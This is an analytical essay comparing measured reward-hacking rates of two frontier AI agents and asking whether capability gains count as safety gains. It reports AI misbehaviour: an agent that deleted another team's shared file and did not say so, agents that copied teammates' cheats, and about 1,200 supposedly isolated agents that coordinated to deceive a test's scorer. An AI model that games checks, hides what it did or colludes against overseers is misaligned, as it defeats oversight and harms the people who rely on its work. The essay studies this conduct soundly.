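OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are a good test of the procedure because they are about equally capable overall. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in November. In December, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than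 Rivals*).

Cheating, or reward hacking, means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Such behaviour may also spread beyond the original tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on tasks open to cheating. The model learned to cheat during training and also behaved worse in other ways.

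The metric is reasonably good. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them, and the metric counts what agents did instead of relying on their answers about what they do. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

The difference between the two models is less secure than it looks. The headline rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The whole gap of 3.3 points could come from a single scenario. Faisal gives no interval for Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% score and an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If Fable's is similar, its standard error is about

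(7.8 − 1.2) / 3.92 ≈ 1.7 points

and the gap is about two standard errors. That is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, even before allowing for uncertainty in GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so a reader can check whether one setting accounts for most of the difference. Both models' distance from Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, is far too large for this kind of doubt.

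Models compared at equal capability are also only roughly equal. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the previous OpenAI model scored 164 on Epoch AI's software-engineering index and the previous Claude Fable 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark of professional tasks but consider it bad at software engineering. It isn't obvious which way these differences would bias a comparison of cheating, because a model that is weaker at a task may be more likely to try to cheat but less able to find a way.

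AISI's study of cheating in cybersecurity tests provides evidence about what capability alone would produce. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was not related to its capability. AISI, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, says more cautiously that training techniques matter substantially and that raw capability is not the only factor. On either account, if two equally capable models differ in their tendency to cheat, the difference more likely comes from how the companies trained them.

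The same study gives a reason not to rank the companies. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The models are older, the tasks are different, and the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, but the order is the reverse of Gray Swan's. The order also changes within Gray Swan's tracker. Google's newest models cheat more than either of the top two, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting injected instructions.

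The tracker compares finished products, so we can't credit its results to either company's safety methods. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Although both come from one company, they may differ in capability and in many parts of their training, so this isn't a same-model comparison either.

An agent could also have a low cheating rate because it gives up on many tasks. For example, one agent might cheat on 1 of 100 tasks, complete 60 honestly and abandon 39, while another cheats on 4, completes 90 honestly and abandons 6. Most people would rather use the second agent, even though it cheats more often, so readers need to consider rates of honest completion alongside cheating rates.

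Results for agents that work alone may not hold for teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

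Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A rate of 0.8% for agents on separate tasks does not predict how often a group like that would cheat.

The comparison supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra probably cheats less than Claude Fable 5.2 on these 25 scenarios, and that a general lead in capability is not the reason. It doesn't support the broader claims that GPT-6.2 Astra is safer overall or that OpenAI does better safety research.

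### When a capability gain is a safety gain

Someone who builds AI products could reasonably object that capability gains that reduce real failures are safety gains, and shouldn't be subtracted from measures of safety progress. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, fewer people get hurt. A patient who receives the right dose benefits equally whether the improvement came from safety researchers or a larger training run.

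The objection is correct when three conditions hold:

- The test measures the harmful failure itself, or something close to it, in conditions like those of actual use.
- People don't respond by using the system so much more, or for so much riskier work, that total harm rises.
- The added capability doesn't increase some other danger by more than it reduces this one.

Narrow systems can often become safer by becoming more capable. If a program that reads X-rays becomes more accurate, it will miss fewer tumours, and the improvement won't help anyone write malware. The program's greater accuracy makes it safer if the hospital uses it on the same patients, with the same checks by doctors.

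The third condition is harder for general-purpose models to meet. Suppose a model's accidents cause 100 units of expected harm a year and its misuse causes 20, for a total of 120. A more capable version cuts the harm from accidents to 60. If the harm from misuse rises to 50, the total falls to 110 and the new version is safer overall. If it rises to 70, the total is 130 and the new version is more dangerous, even though every accident benchmark has improved.

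Ren and colleagues stress the second outcome, citing the WMDP results. Those results don't show that this outcome is typical, because a test of knowledge doesn't measure how often people carry out attacks or how well safeguards stop them. Nobody can estimate these with much confidence for a leading model. A company that says its new model has lowered overall risk is therefore making a much bigger claim than a company that reports fewer mistakes of a particular kind.

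The objection also doesn't show that safety researchers deserve the credit. A company could accurately write that its new model makes half as many medication errors, mostly because it is more capable. Customers would find this useful, and a funder would learn that the improvement didn't need a safety grant.
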